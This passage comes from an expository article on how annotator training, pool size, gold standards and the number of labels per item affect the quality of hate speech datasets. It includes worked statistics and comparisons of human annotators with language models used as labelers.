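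The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the prescriptive group's prompt, unlike the control group's, also asked for "objective judgments" and told people to disregard their feelings. That wording may have contributed to the difference, though it seems unlikely to account for most of it. The experiment also measured only agreement, so it does not show whether the 20 annotators applied the guidelines as their writers intended, or whether training would have improved the labels further.

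Screen layout and question order can change the labels even when all annotators have the same instructions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave 917 crowd workers the same tutorial with definitions and examples, then randomly assigned them to five screen layouts. Workers who answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen called 26.8% of the labelled tweets hateful, compared with 33.5% for workers who judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language. The experiment cannot show how much the tutorial helped, because every worker had it. But the results suggest that dataset builders who want consistent labels should keep the layout and question order fixed as well as the guidelines.

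### Whether small pools are more consistent

Pool size does not directly affect average agreement between pairs of annotators. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of giving a post its usual label, any two agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whether the pool has three people or 300. Kappa and alpha are based on such comparisons, so adding similar annotators makes the score more precise without lowering it on average. But larger pools are unanimous less often. Under the same assumption, three annotators all agree on 73% of posts and ten on only 35%, so a small pool looks more consistent if researchers count unanimous posts.

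Small pools do not always reach high agreement. The moderate alphas in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* came from just six annotators. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a toxicity dataset, six students trained in three rounds and reached an alpha of 0.56. The ToxiREX annotators worked in groups of three, and their Fleiss' kappa for whether a comment might be toxic ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across languages. Experts labelled only English and Dutch, where kappa was 0.35 and 0.32, no higher than in the languages students labelled.

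These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 0.78 from Röttger and colleagues' crowd workers, because the posts and questions differ. Published kappas in hate speech research range from 0.19 to 0.982, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), and complicated label schemes usually produce lower agreement than yes-or-no questions. A small pool answering a simple question could therefore easily show higher agreement than a large pool answering a hard one.

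More useful evidence comes from *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), where the group stayed the same size but its members changed. Three experienced annotators reached 62% exact agreement on whether a text contained stigma. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two of them and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11. This suggests that shared experience mattered more than group size, but the rounds were small and the newcomer may have been an unusually poor match. The Twitter study described earlier avoided such a drop by having its replacement annotator practise first.

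Pool size and training are hard to separate in existing datasets because each additional annotator costs money to train. The 90-minute training session took up 5% of each GAHD annotator's 30 hours. For the 17,280 participants in the Stanford toxicity dataset, the same session would have lasted about seven times as long as the 13-minute task. At the same rate of pay, it would have added about $120,000 to a dataset whose payments came to about $27,000. Builders who invest in training therefore have good reason to hire a few people and give each a lot of work. Meetings are another reason to keep the pool small, because thousands of people can't discuss a disputed post the way seven can.

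As a result, comparisons between expert and crowd pools usually vary several things at once. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.58 between experts and 0.36 between crowd workers. The difference could come from the experts' knowledge, how the researchers selected them or how carefully they worked, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

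Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, analysed 346 agreement scores from 96 studies of word meanings and speech transcription. They identified three separate influences on agreement: the number of annotators, whether they were trained, and how intensive the training was. Pool size may therefore affect agreement independently of training. But the studies were not experiments on pool size, and projects with more annotators may have differed in other ways. The findings may also apply less well to hate speech, because judging it depends more on personal values than transcribing speech does.

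A direct test would require recruiting all annotators from one source and assigning them at random to small or large pools, with and without training, while keeping the guidelines and posts the same. None of the studies above did this, including those from 2025 and 2026. The TikTok researchers screened their crowd workers but did not compare them with unscreened ones. Röttger and colleagues' experiment remains the clearest evidence on any single part of the process. It tested written guidelines, which are the easiest part to extend to a large pool because sending them to another thousand people costs nothing extra, although those people need paid time to read them.

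### Whether annotators repeat their own labels

Training might also make individual annotators more consistent with themselves. The limited evidence on hate speech suggests that untrained annotators are not very consistent. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The participants were Prolific workers who received a short definition and two examples but no training. The 22 who passed every attention check repeated their label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49.

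Self-agreement was slightly higher when a text appeared in the other language the second time (76.9%) than when it appeared in the same language (72.3%), though the researchers had expected the opposite. Self-agreement did not fall further with longer gaps, but few people had waited that long. Differences between individuals were much larger, with the steadiest annotator repeating 91.6% of their labels and the least steady only 20%. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the least steady annotator had probably changed their threshold for hate speech rather than stopped paying attention.

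Different annotators in this experiment agreed with one another on 64.2% of labels, while individual annotators agreed with themselves on 74.5%. If they had all held the same views and been inconsistent in the same way, the two figures would have been about equal. By this rough estimate, individual inconsistency could account for about 70% of the disagreement between annotators (25.5 of 35.8 percentage points), and differences in their views or thresholds for the rest. Guidelines could reduce both by giving annotators a common rule to refer back to.

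Annotators also change their own labels on tasks other than hate speech labelling. Abercrombie and colleagues gave the crowd workers in their offensive-language experiment three other tasks. Workers repeated 72.6% of their labels when judging whether one sentence follows from another, slightly fewer than for offensive language. They repeated only 80.5% even when judging whether a word such as "it" refers to something. All four tasks used items on which annotators were known to disagree.

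Trained annotators may be more consistent. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran knew of only one comparable figure, a kappa of 0.89 from experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision. That is much higher than 0.49, but the experts also worked on different texts, and the time between their two rounds may have differed. Many language technology projects repeat items within a single session, when people can still remember their first answer.

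Builders can also get steadier labels by combining several people's answers. In the bilingual experiment, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, compared with 74.5% for individual labels. Each majority label combined answers from 22 people, far more than most hate speech datasets have per text.

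## Trained annotators and crowd workers compared on the same posts

Some researchers give the same posts to trained annotators and crowd workers, so differences between the posts cannot explain differences between the labels. The groups still differ in more than training, and someone has to decide which labels count as correct.

### Five groups and 494 newspaper comments

In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) had 204 people in five groups label German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers. The newspapers' moderators also supplied comments they had hidden or deleted. The researchers started with 500 comments posted under more than 60 articles and dropped six that they could not get labelled consistently across all the groups.

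Annotators in every group first decided whether a comment was harmful. They then labelled a harmful comment as hate speech if it attacked people as members of a group, and as toxic speech otherwise. This makes "toxic" a narrower term than in most of the datasets described so far. At least three people from each group labelled each comment. If there were more than three labels, the researchers sampled three. The majority label became the group's label.

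| Group | People | Alpha (harmful or not) | Comments with three matching labels | Labels per person, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained research assistants | 3 | 0.506 | 63% | 494 |
| Activists from a partner NGO | 107 | 0.458 | 66% | 14 |
| Prolific workers | 53 | 0.391 | 55% | 28 |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | 0.335 | 51% | 62 |
| Appen workers | 17 | 0.080 | 31% | 87 |

The last column shows the average number of labels per group member, based on the 1,482 labels the researchers used from each group. They left out further labels from some activists and Appen workers.

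Group size does not explain the ranking. The smallest group agreed most, but the largest came second, and the 17 workers from Appen, a data annotation company, came last. Among the four groups other than the research assistants, alpha rises with size, but this is probably a coincidence because the researchers recruited each group differently. Practice does not explain the ranking either, since the Appen workers labelled more comments each than anyone except the research assistants.

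The figure for Prolific workers (0.391) is much closer to that for research assistants (0.506) than to that for workers on the other crowdsourcing platform (0.080). A finding about crowd workers from one platform may therefore not hold on another.

The activists had a lower alpha than the research assistants, even though all three labels matched on more of their comments. The activists called fewer comments harmful, so their labels matched more often by chance. Working back from the published figures, chance agreement was about 58% of comments for the activists and about 50% for the research assistants.

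### How close each group came to the experts' labels

Three of the paper's authors labelled all the comments themselves to produce a gold standard, which contains 238 harmful comments and 256 harmless ones. Umansky and colleagues then scored each group's majority labels against it with three measures. Precision is the share of the comments a group called harmful that are harmful according to the gold standard. Recall is the share of the 238 harmful comments that the group found. F1 combines them and is low if either is low:

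F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The research assistants came closest to the gold standard, with an F1 of 0.84 for judging whether posts were harmful and 0.71 when they also had to separate hate speech from toxic speech. The researchers also gave the annotators' instructions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, without further training. It scored 0.79 on the first task and 0.65 on the second. The other groups of annotators scored no higher than the model on the first task and lower than it on the second.

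The ranking of the other groups depends on the task. Prolific workers came second overall, but the activists had higher precision and recall when distinguishing hate speech from toxic speech. Citizen scientists did well at recognising harmful comments but had trouble separating the two kinds. Appen workers did much worse than the research assistants on both tasks.

The activists had the highest precision of any group on the first task, and the lowest recall. The experts usually agreed when the activists called a comment harmful, but the activists missed many comments that the experts considered harmful. Umansky and colleagues suggest that people with a high threshold for calling a comment harmful may have dominated the majority votes. They add that activists who took part only occasionally had little chance to develop a consistent standard.

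GPT-4o-mini made the opposite kind of error. It found 226 of the 238 harmful comments but also flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.95. In the supplement by Umansky and colleagues, adding a short United Nations definition of hate speech to the prompt reduced the number of harmless comments wrongly flagged from 106 to 62 but raised the number of harmful comments missed from 12 to 58. F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, so F1 scores alone would barely reveal the change.

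### Who sets the gold standard

The experts who produced the gold standard also wrote the paper and chose its definition of hate speech. If the research assistants learned that definition in training, their high score partly reflects having learned to answer as the experts would. An activist who judged just as carefully but had a different idea of hate speech would score lower.

Umansky and colleagues acknowledge that hate speech has no absolute ground truth, and took some precautions. The experts first labelled the comments independently, with agreement (alpha) of 0.761 on whether a comment was harmful and 0.728 on the three categories. They then discussed the roughly 20% of comments on which they differed until they reached consensus. One expert had long experience with marginalised groups.

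The independent labels show that the gold standard is more than one person's opinion and that three people could apply the definition in much the same way. They don't show that people outside the project would read it as the three authors did, since colleagues who have worked on a definition together are likely to share an interpretation. Before the discussions, at least one expert had flagged 124 of the disputed comments as hateful or otherwise harmful, and 44 of these were finally labelled harmless. Some experts may have changed their labels out of deference rather than because they were persuaded. The third precaution could correct some misreadings, but one person can't speak for all the groups that the comments attack.

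The objection is more serious for some uses of the labels than for others. In a prescriptive project, where the researchers' definition is the standard, an F1 of 0.84 is good evidence that trained assistants are the better choice, but not that they are better judges of hate speech in general. The objection matters most for the activists, because their high precision suggests that they recognised the same kind of harm as the experts but set a higher threshold for labelling it hate speech. A descriptive project would record that difference as a view, although it is an error when scored against the gold standard.

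The research assistants had the highest agreement scores too, and these do not depend on the gold standard. But a shared interpretation learned in training would also raise their agreement, so these scores are not conclusive.

Even people who know a project's guidelines well may reject its gold labels. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who had worked on a dataset of German newspaper comments relabelled 91 comments from its test set. Each disagreed with the existing labels on 16 to 26 comments, and all four considered the existing label wrong in five cases. All four gave the same label to only 51 comments. Missing context, which individual annotators reported for 18 to 45 comments, was part of the problem. After seeing a few examples, GPT-4o matched the annotators on all 51 unanimous comments. A test limited to those comments would therefore have given the model a perfect score without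 measuring its performance on the other 40.

Researchers can also compare annotators without writing a gold standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled, and works as follows:

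1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. If the annotator chose "hateful" and the model and two remaining annotators chose "not hateful", the model does better on that item.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the annotator over all items, after an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
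4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

At least one model passed Calderon and colleagues' test on nine of the ten datasets they tried, which covered many tasks besides hate speech. A similar test could show whether a research assistant or a crowd worker better predicts other annotators' labels. However, it would treat the judgements of whoever is in the pool as the standard. An activist who recognises a coded insult that nobody else knows would do badly, because the basic procedure rewards agreement with the others. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks that takes more account of minority opinions.

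### Newspaper moderators and activists as experts

Professional moderators' decisions provide a standard independent of researchers. For *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (2021), Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues obtained 85,000 comments from the German newspaper Rheinische Post, whose moderators check every comment before it appears. The researchers included all 7,141 available blocked comments and drew the rest at random from those the moderators had approved. No comment was longer than 500 characters.

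Five crowd workers then judged whether each comment was fit to publish and, if not, gave reasons such as racism, threats or advertising. To take part, workers had to label at least 15 of 20 test comments correctly. They were also given an attention check every 20 comments and a comment with a known answer every 50. Each of the 603 workers was allowed to label at most 1,000 comments. Despite this screening, alpha among the workers was only 0.19.

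| Workers who rejected the comment | Comments | Blocked by moderators | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56,167 | 2,507 | 4% |
| At least one | 28,833 | 4,634 | 16% |
| At least two | 11,193 | 2,808 | 25% |
| At least three | 4,516 | 1,516 | 34% |
| At least four | 1,628 | 686 | 42% |
| All five | 419 | 211 | 50% |

(Assenmacher and colleagues describe the 28,833 comments as rejected by only one worker, but the counts add up to 85,000 only if this means at least one.)

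The more workers rejected a comment, the more likely the moderators were to have blocked it, but the overlap was small throughout. The crowd's majority vote rejected 4,516 comments and the moderators blocked 7,141, but only 1,516 comments were in both sets. Cohen's kappa between the majority vote and the moderators' decisions was about 0.21. Moderators and workers agreed on 90% of all comments mainly because both accepted most of them.

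Combining five people's labels should remove some individual mistakes, so a kappa this low suggests that the two groups were judging partly different things. No worker objected to 2,507 of the blocked comments, about a third of the total. Assenmacher and colleagues point out that moderators often know which accounts to watch, something the text of a single comment doesn't reveal. So although a moderator's decision is a good record of how a newspaper enforces its rules, it's a poor test of whether a crowd worker can recognise abuse from the text.

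Activists offer another kind of expertise. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) argues that lived experience can qualify someone to label data, much as medical work qualifies a doctor to label medical images. It cites a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which hate speech labels that included the perspectives of feminist and anti-racist activists led to better models. That study supports using annotators who know the subject, but it does not show that every activist will produce useful labels. The activists in the Swiss study came from a women's rights organisation, and their labels were too cautious by the researchers' standard.

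Later work also questioned the Twitter data used in early hate speech research. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports that two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in a related 2016 dataset by Waseem and Hovy. One user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well on such data by learning how two people write, so a higher score is weak evidence that the labels, whoever supplied them, would help a classifier recognise hate from other people.

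### What label quality does to a trained model

Umansky and colleagues also tested whether better labels produce a better classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on labelled comments from their own dataset. For each annotator group, they trained one version on 100 comments and another on 250, using the same comments for every group so that only the labels differed. The table shows results for classifying comments as harmful or not, calculated from the error counts in the supplement.

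| Labels used for fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants, 250 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Prolific workers, 250 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Citizen scientists, 250 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Activists, 250 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Appen workers, 250 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| None, with the annotators' instructions | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| None, with the fine-tuning prompt | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

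With the research assistants' labels, the model flagged fewer harmless comments (40 instead of 106) but missed more harmful ones (39 instead of 12). Umansky and colleagues conclude that labels improve the model only if they come from a group that labels better than the untuned model does. They recommend paying trained assistants for a few hundred good labels rather than buying many cheap ones.

The models also reproduced their annotators' tendencies. The model fine-tuned on the activists' labels had high precision and low recall, as the activists did. It flagged only 151 comments, while the gold standard contains 238 harmful ones. The model fine-tuned on the research assistants' labels flagged 239.

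More labels helped only when they were good enough. As the number of comments increased from 100 to 250, F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.83 with the research assistants' labels and from 0.76 to 0.77 with the Prolific workers' labels. It fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with the activists' labels and from 0.74 to 0.68 with the Appen workers' labels.

The comparison with the untuned model is less clear than Umansky and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The untuned model scored an F1 of 0.79 when prompted with the annotators' instructions, but the fine-tuned models received a different prompt, to choose directly among the three categories. With that prompt, the untuned model scores 0.75 if both "hate speech" and "toxic speech" count as harmful. The supplement reports 0.536 because it counts "toxic speech" as harmless in that one calculation. Compared with 0.75, fine-tuning on labels from Prolific workers and citizen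 scientists improved the score slightly, though a two-point difference on 494 comments could be due to chance. The research assistants' labels still produced a clear gain, and the labels from activists and Appen workers still made the model worse.

A second problem is that all the fine-tuned models were apparently tested on the comments they had trained on, since the error counts for each model add up to 494. A model that memorised its 250 training labels would repeat them on about half the test, and would score well if those labels were close to the gold standard. This probably exaggerates the differences between the groups. A test on new comments would show how much of the gain remains.

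A classifier can also score well because its labels are easy to predict, even if they are wrong. Assenmacher and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on the moderators' decisions and on the crowd's, and tested each on labels from the same source. They measured how often the classifier ranked a random abusive comment above a random acceptable one, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier trained on crowd labels scored 0.914 when three of the five workers had to reject a comment for it to count as abusive, and 0.889 when two rejections were enough. The one trained on moderators' decisions scored 0.791. The researchers warn against concluding that the moderators' decisions were worse. Comments that most workers reject may contain more obvious abuse, and a classifier cannot learn what a moderator knows about an account.

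Testing the classifiers on the same outside data would be fairer. When the researchers tested theirs on comments from another newspaper, Der Standard, the one trained on the two-rejection labels scored only 0.65, so good results on the original newspaper did not carry over well.

### Crowd labels against a newer model

Stronger models have replaced GPT-4o-mini, so human labels probably have to be better than those in the Swiss study to improve on what a model can do alone. Labelled data could still be useful for training smaller classifiers, which are cheaper to run on millions of posts. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) found that such classifiers beat prompted language models on most real-world test sets in eight non-English languages, although the models it tested are also dated now.

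*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared Prolific workers with GPT-5.2 as sources of training labels for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Researchers trained four types of small classifier on each set of labels and scored them with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile comments and all others.

| Training labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
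| 3,800 from crowd workers | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2, same comments | $6 | 0.703–0.710 |
| 25,974 from GPT-5.2 | $43 | 0.730–0.735 |

Crowd workers' labels were slightly more useful individually than GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.2 could label about seven times as many comments for a seventh of the price, and the extra comments made up for the difference.

Classifiers trained on crowd labels made different errors from those trained on GPT-5.2 labels. For one of the four classifier types, training on crowd labels led to an average of 124 false alarms and 87 misses in a test of about 1,020 comments, while training on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels led to 243 false alarms and 21 misses. The classifier trained on GPT-5.2 labels was also more confident when it wrongly flagged a comment, so a moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would catch fewer of its false alarms. For a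 team that reviews everything a classifier flags, the smaller number of misses might matter more.

The objection to the Swiss gold standard also applies here in a different form, because the same crowd workers supplied both the training and test labels. This gave an advantage to a classifier trained on their labels. The researchers acknowledge this and note that experts might have agreed with GPT-5.2 on some comments.

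The disagreements came mostly from different interpretations of the category. The workers and GPT-5.2 agreed on only 45% of comments about border control. In all 18 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled a comment aimed at politicians or policy, such as "Who opened the borders?", as hostile to immigrants, and the workers did not. The workers' labels followed the definition more closely here. The disputed comments about Islam attacked Muslims without mentioning immigration. The workers first had to say whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and a "no" automatically made it "not hostile", however hateful it was. GPT-5.2 received a single prompt without that step.

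Some of the difference between the crowd and the model may therefore come from the use of different questions. The researchers split the crowd's decision into two yes-or-no questions because annotators in a pilot did not consistently follow one overall definition. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports a similar problem with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of them labelled pornographic tweets as hateful in early rounds, and that paper's team rewrote the guidelines before collecting the labels for its experiments.

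## How many annotators each item needs

Hate speech datasets usually have two or three annotators per item. Whether that is enough depends on what the labels are for. Finding the correct label for a post takes fewer people than measuring what share of the public finds it hateful. Builders who only want to know which of two classifiers is better may do best with one label per post.

### One correct label

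Prescriptive projects use additional annotators to outvote mistakes. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) calculated how well this works when annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently.

Suppose each annotator labels 80% of posts correctly. The majority of three is correct if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the person who is wrong, so the probability of exactly two being right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority label is therefore correct for 89.6% of posts. For any odd number of annotators K who are each correct with probability p, the formula adds up all the outcomes in which more than half are right:

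majority accuracy = Σ C(K, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(K − i), for i from (K + 1)/2 to K

Here i is the number of annotators who are right, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from K.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
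| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |

When annotators are accurate, a few per post are enough. At 90% accuracy, going from one annotator to three cuts the errors per 1,000 posts from 100 to 28, while going from five to seven cuts them only from nine to three. Extra annotators only partly make up for low accuracy. Seven people who are each right 60% of the time are less accurate together than one person who is right 80% of the time, so training that raised accuracy from 60% to 80% would improve the labels more than collecting six extra labels per post. If annotators are wrong more often than right, the majority label gets worse as the group grows.

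Builders can get the accuracy of three annotators with fewer labels by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. When the first two agree, a third label cannot change the majority. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions this approach but notes that it is harder to organise. If each annotator is 80% accurate, two annotators disagree on 32% of posts, so 10,000 posts would need about 23,200 labels instead of 30,000.

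A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Sheng and colleagues calculated that if three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best of them. With 95%, 80% and 65%, the majority reaches only 91%, so the builders would do better to use the best annotator's labels alone, provided they knew who that was.

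### Mistakes that annotators share

These calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently and that every post is equally difficult. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic. In hate speech labelling, annotators from similar backgrounds may all miss the same coded insult, or all mistake a joke between members of a minority group for an attack on that group.

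Suppose that 80% of posts are easy, and each annotator labels them correctly 90% of the time. The other 20% contain coded language that most of the pool doesn't know, and each annotator labels these correctly only 40% of the time. Individual accuracy is still 80% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). But the majority of three is right on 84.8% of posts, compared with 89.6% if each annotator had an 80% chance of being right on every post. For the majority of five, the figures are 85.7% and 94.2%. With seven annotators, accuracy falls slightly to 85.6%. It approaches 80% as more annotators are added, because the majority gets nearly all the easy posts right and nearly all the coded ones wrong.

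Dorner and Hardt describe an extreme case in which all annotators get the same posts right and the same posts wrong. A majority vote is then no more accurate than one annotator's labels, however many people take part.

Extra labels can also make a shared mistake harder to notice. If each annotator has a 40% chance of labelling a coded insult correctly, the majority of 25 will be wrong about 85% of the time. The builders would typically see 15 people call the post harmless and ten call it hateful, which looks the same as a harmless post that ten people misjudged. Publishing the individual labels would at least show that annotators disagreed.

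Better guidelines or different annotators can correct a shared mistake. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample of posts, then using the disagreements to revise the instructions and the choice of annotators. They suggest giving posts to people with relevant knowledge where necessary. The aim is for annotators to be right more often than wrong on every post, because a majority vote helps only when they are.

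### A stable average

Some builders want a score for each post, such as the average of several severity ratings, rather than a yes-or-no label. The reliability of these averages is how closely they would match the averages from a new group of annotators of the same size. It normally ranges from 0, when the averages are pure noise, to 1, when a new group would reproduce them exactly.

Ratings vary because posts differ in severity and because people rate the same post differently. The reliability of one annotator, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between posts. Averaging K independent ratings leaves those differences unchanged but divides the variance among annotators by K. Working this through gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average, R:

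R = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three annotators reach a reliability of 0.75 and four reach 0.8. If ρ is 0.2, three annotators reach only 0.43, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a dataset of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. In the original dataset, 13 people rated every pair. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the 13-person average had a reliability of 0.95, as the formula predicts. The researchers then had crowd workers repeat the exercise twice. Individual ratings from the two rounds agreed with an alpha of only 0.57, but the 13-person averages agreed with an alpha of 0.94. With just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability would rise with the number of raters.

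Wong and Paritosh conclude that researchers who publish averaged labels but report only the agreement between individual annotators make their data look less reliable than it is. They recommend also reporting the reliability of the averages, because this describes the published data, while agreement between individuals describes the labelling process.

Whether experts or crowd workers are more reliable can depend on how many of each rate an item. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to compare panels of three experts with panels of five crowd workers. When they rated coherence, a single expert was more reliable than a single crowd worker (0.56 against 0.49), but the average of five crowd workers was more reliable than the average of three experts (0.83 against 0.79). With only three crowd workers, the reliability of their average would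 have been about 0.75.

For hate speech, kappa and alpha can serve as rough substitutes for ρ. In the Swiss newspaper study, alpha was 0.506 for the research assistants and 0.080 for the Appen workers. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take four research assistants or 46 Appen workers. These numbers are approximate because kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement rather than dividing up variance. Wong and Paritosh point out that one version of kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, is equivalent to ρ. They know of no corresponding formula for the reliability of a majority vote. Builders can measure that by having two separate groups label the same posts and comparing the groups' majority labels.

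A value of ρ from one dataset may not apply to another, even if the annotators are equally skilled. In the earlier example, the same two annotators had a kappa of 0.72 when half the posts were hateful and 0.41 when 5% were. Averaging labels from such annotators would take two people per post to reach a reliability of 0.8 in the first case and six in the second.

### The share of people who find a post hateful

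Builders of a descriptive dataset may want to know what share of a population finds each post hateful. If the annotators are a random sample of that population, the standard error (the typical distance between the share in the sample and the true share) is:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / K)

where s is the true share. The error is largest when opinion is evenly split.

| Annotators per item | Standard error at an even split |
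|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

If half the population finds a post hateful, five annotators have a 37.5% chance of voting four-to-one or unanimously, which would lead builders to think that most people agree about it. Even with 100 annotators, the share who label it hateful could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators. Posts on which most people agree need fewer annotators for the same precision. If 10% of the population finds a post hateful, the standard error is 0.13 with five annotators and 0.03 with 100.

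Researchers who only need an average over many posts need far fewer labels on each. For 1,000 posts that divide annotators evenly, with five labels per post and every label from a different person, the error from the choice of annotators is about 0.007. The error would be larger if the same few people labelled everything, because their thresholds would affect every post.

The formula covers only random error. One hundred annotators from an unrepresentative pool would give a precise estimate of that pool's opinion. Even with a representative pool, some posts may have no annotator from a small minority.

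### Comparing two models on a fixed budget

Developers often use human labels to decide which of two models is better. With money for 1,000 labels, they could have one person label each of 1,000 posts, or 100 people label each of 10 posts. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals.

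Nobody has labelled enough posts with enough annotators to test every combination directly, so researchers use simulations. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, a study that appeared in its final form in 2026, worked as follows:

1. They took a real dataset and measured how average ratings vary between items and how much people differ on the same item.
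2. They generated artificial items with the same pattern, each with K human ratings.
3. They generated K ratings per item from two artificial models. Model A followed the same distribution as the human ratings. Model B's average on each item was shifted up or down by a random amount, up to a limit called ε (epsilon).
4. They scored both models against the human ratings and recorded the difference.
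5. They mixed the two models' answers together to see how often a difference that large would arise if the models were equally good. This proportion is the p-value. Below 0.05, researchers conventionally call a difference significant.

Model A is better by design, so a good test should detect the difference. Homan and colleagues repeated the procedure thousands of times for many combinations of N and K, and recorded the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. The table shows their results for the six datasets on abusive or offensive language. The metric is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's average rating of an item and the human average. ε is 0.1.

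| Dataset | Smallest sufficient budget (labels) | Best K | Items this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 4,000 | 10 | 400 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech about Brexit) | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

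Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten responses per item are often too few. The real HS-Brexit dataset has 1,120 tweets with six labels each, or about 6,700 labels in total, far fewer than the 100,000 that the simulation required.

The results also depend on how different the models are. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 200 labels, one per item, were enough when ε was 0.2. When ε was 0.05, the smallest sufficient budget was 20,000 labels, and 100 per item worked best. Developers comparing two good models, which may differ only slightly, therefore need much more data than those comparing a good model with a poor one.

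Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, applied a similar method to categorical labels rather than ratings. Model A again copied the distribution of human answers, while model B mixed it with random noise. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 annotators per item. For every dataset, at most 1,000 labels were enough on at least one metric, and the best K at these small budgets was almost always above 10.

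The table compares two of their metrics, with noise making up 30% of model B's distribution. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's full distribution of answers is from the human distribution.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget and best K | Total variation: budget and best K |
|---|---|---|
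| Stanford toxicity | 2,500, K = 1 | 1,000, K = 120 |
| DICES-350 (chatbot safety) | 1,000, K = 1 | 500, K = 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness in 21 countries) | 2,500, K = 2 | 1,000, K = 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250, K = 1 | 250, K = 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500, K = 100 | 250, K = 240 |

Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, say that three to five raters per item are often not enough and that developers often need more than ten. This fairly summarises the results for total variation, but for accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five datasets. Korn and Welty also recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote.

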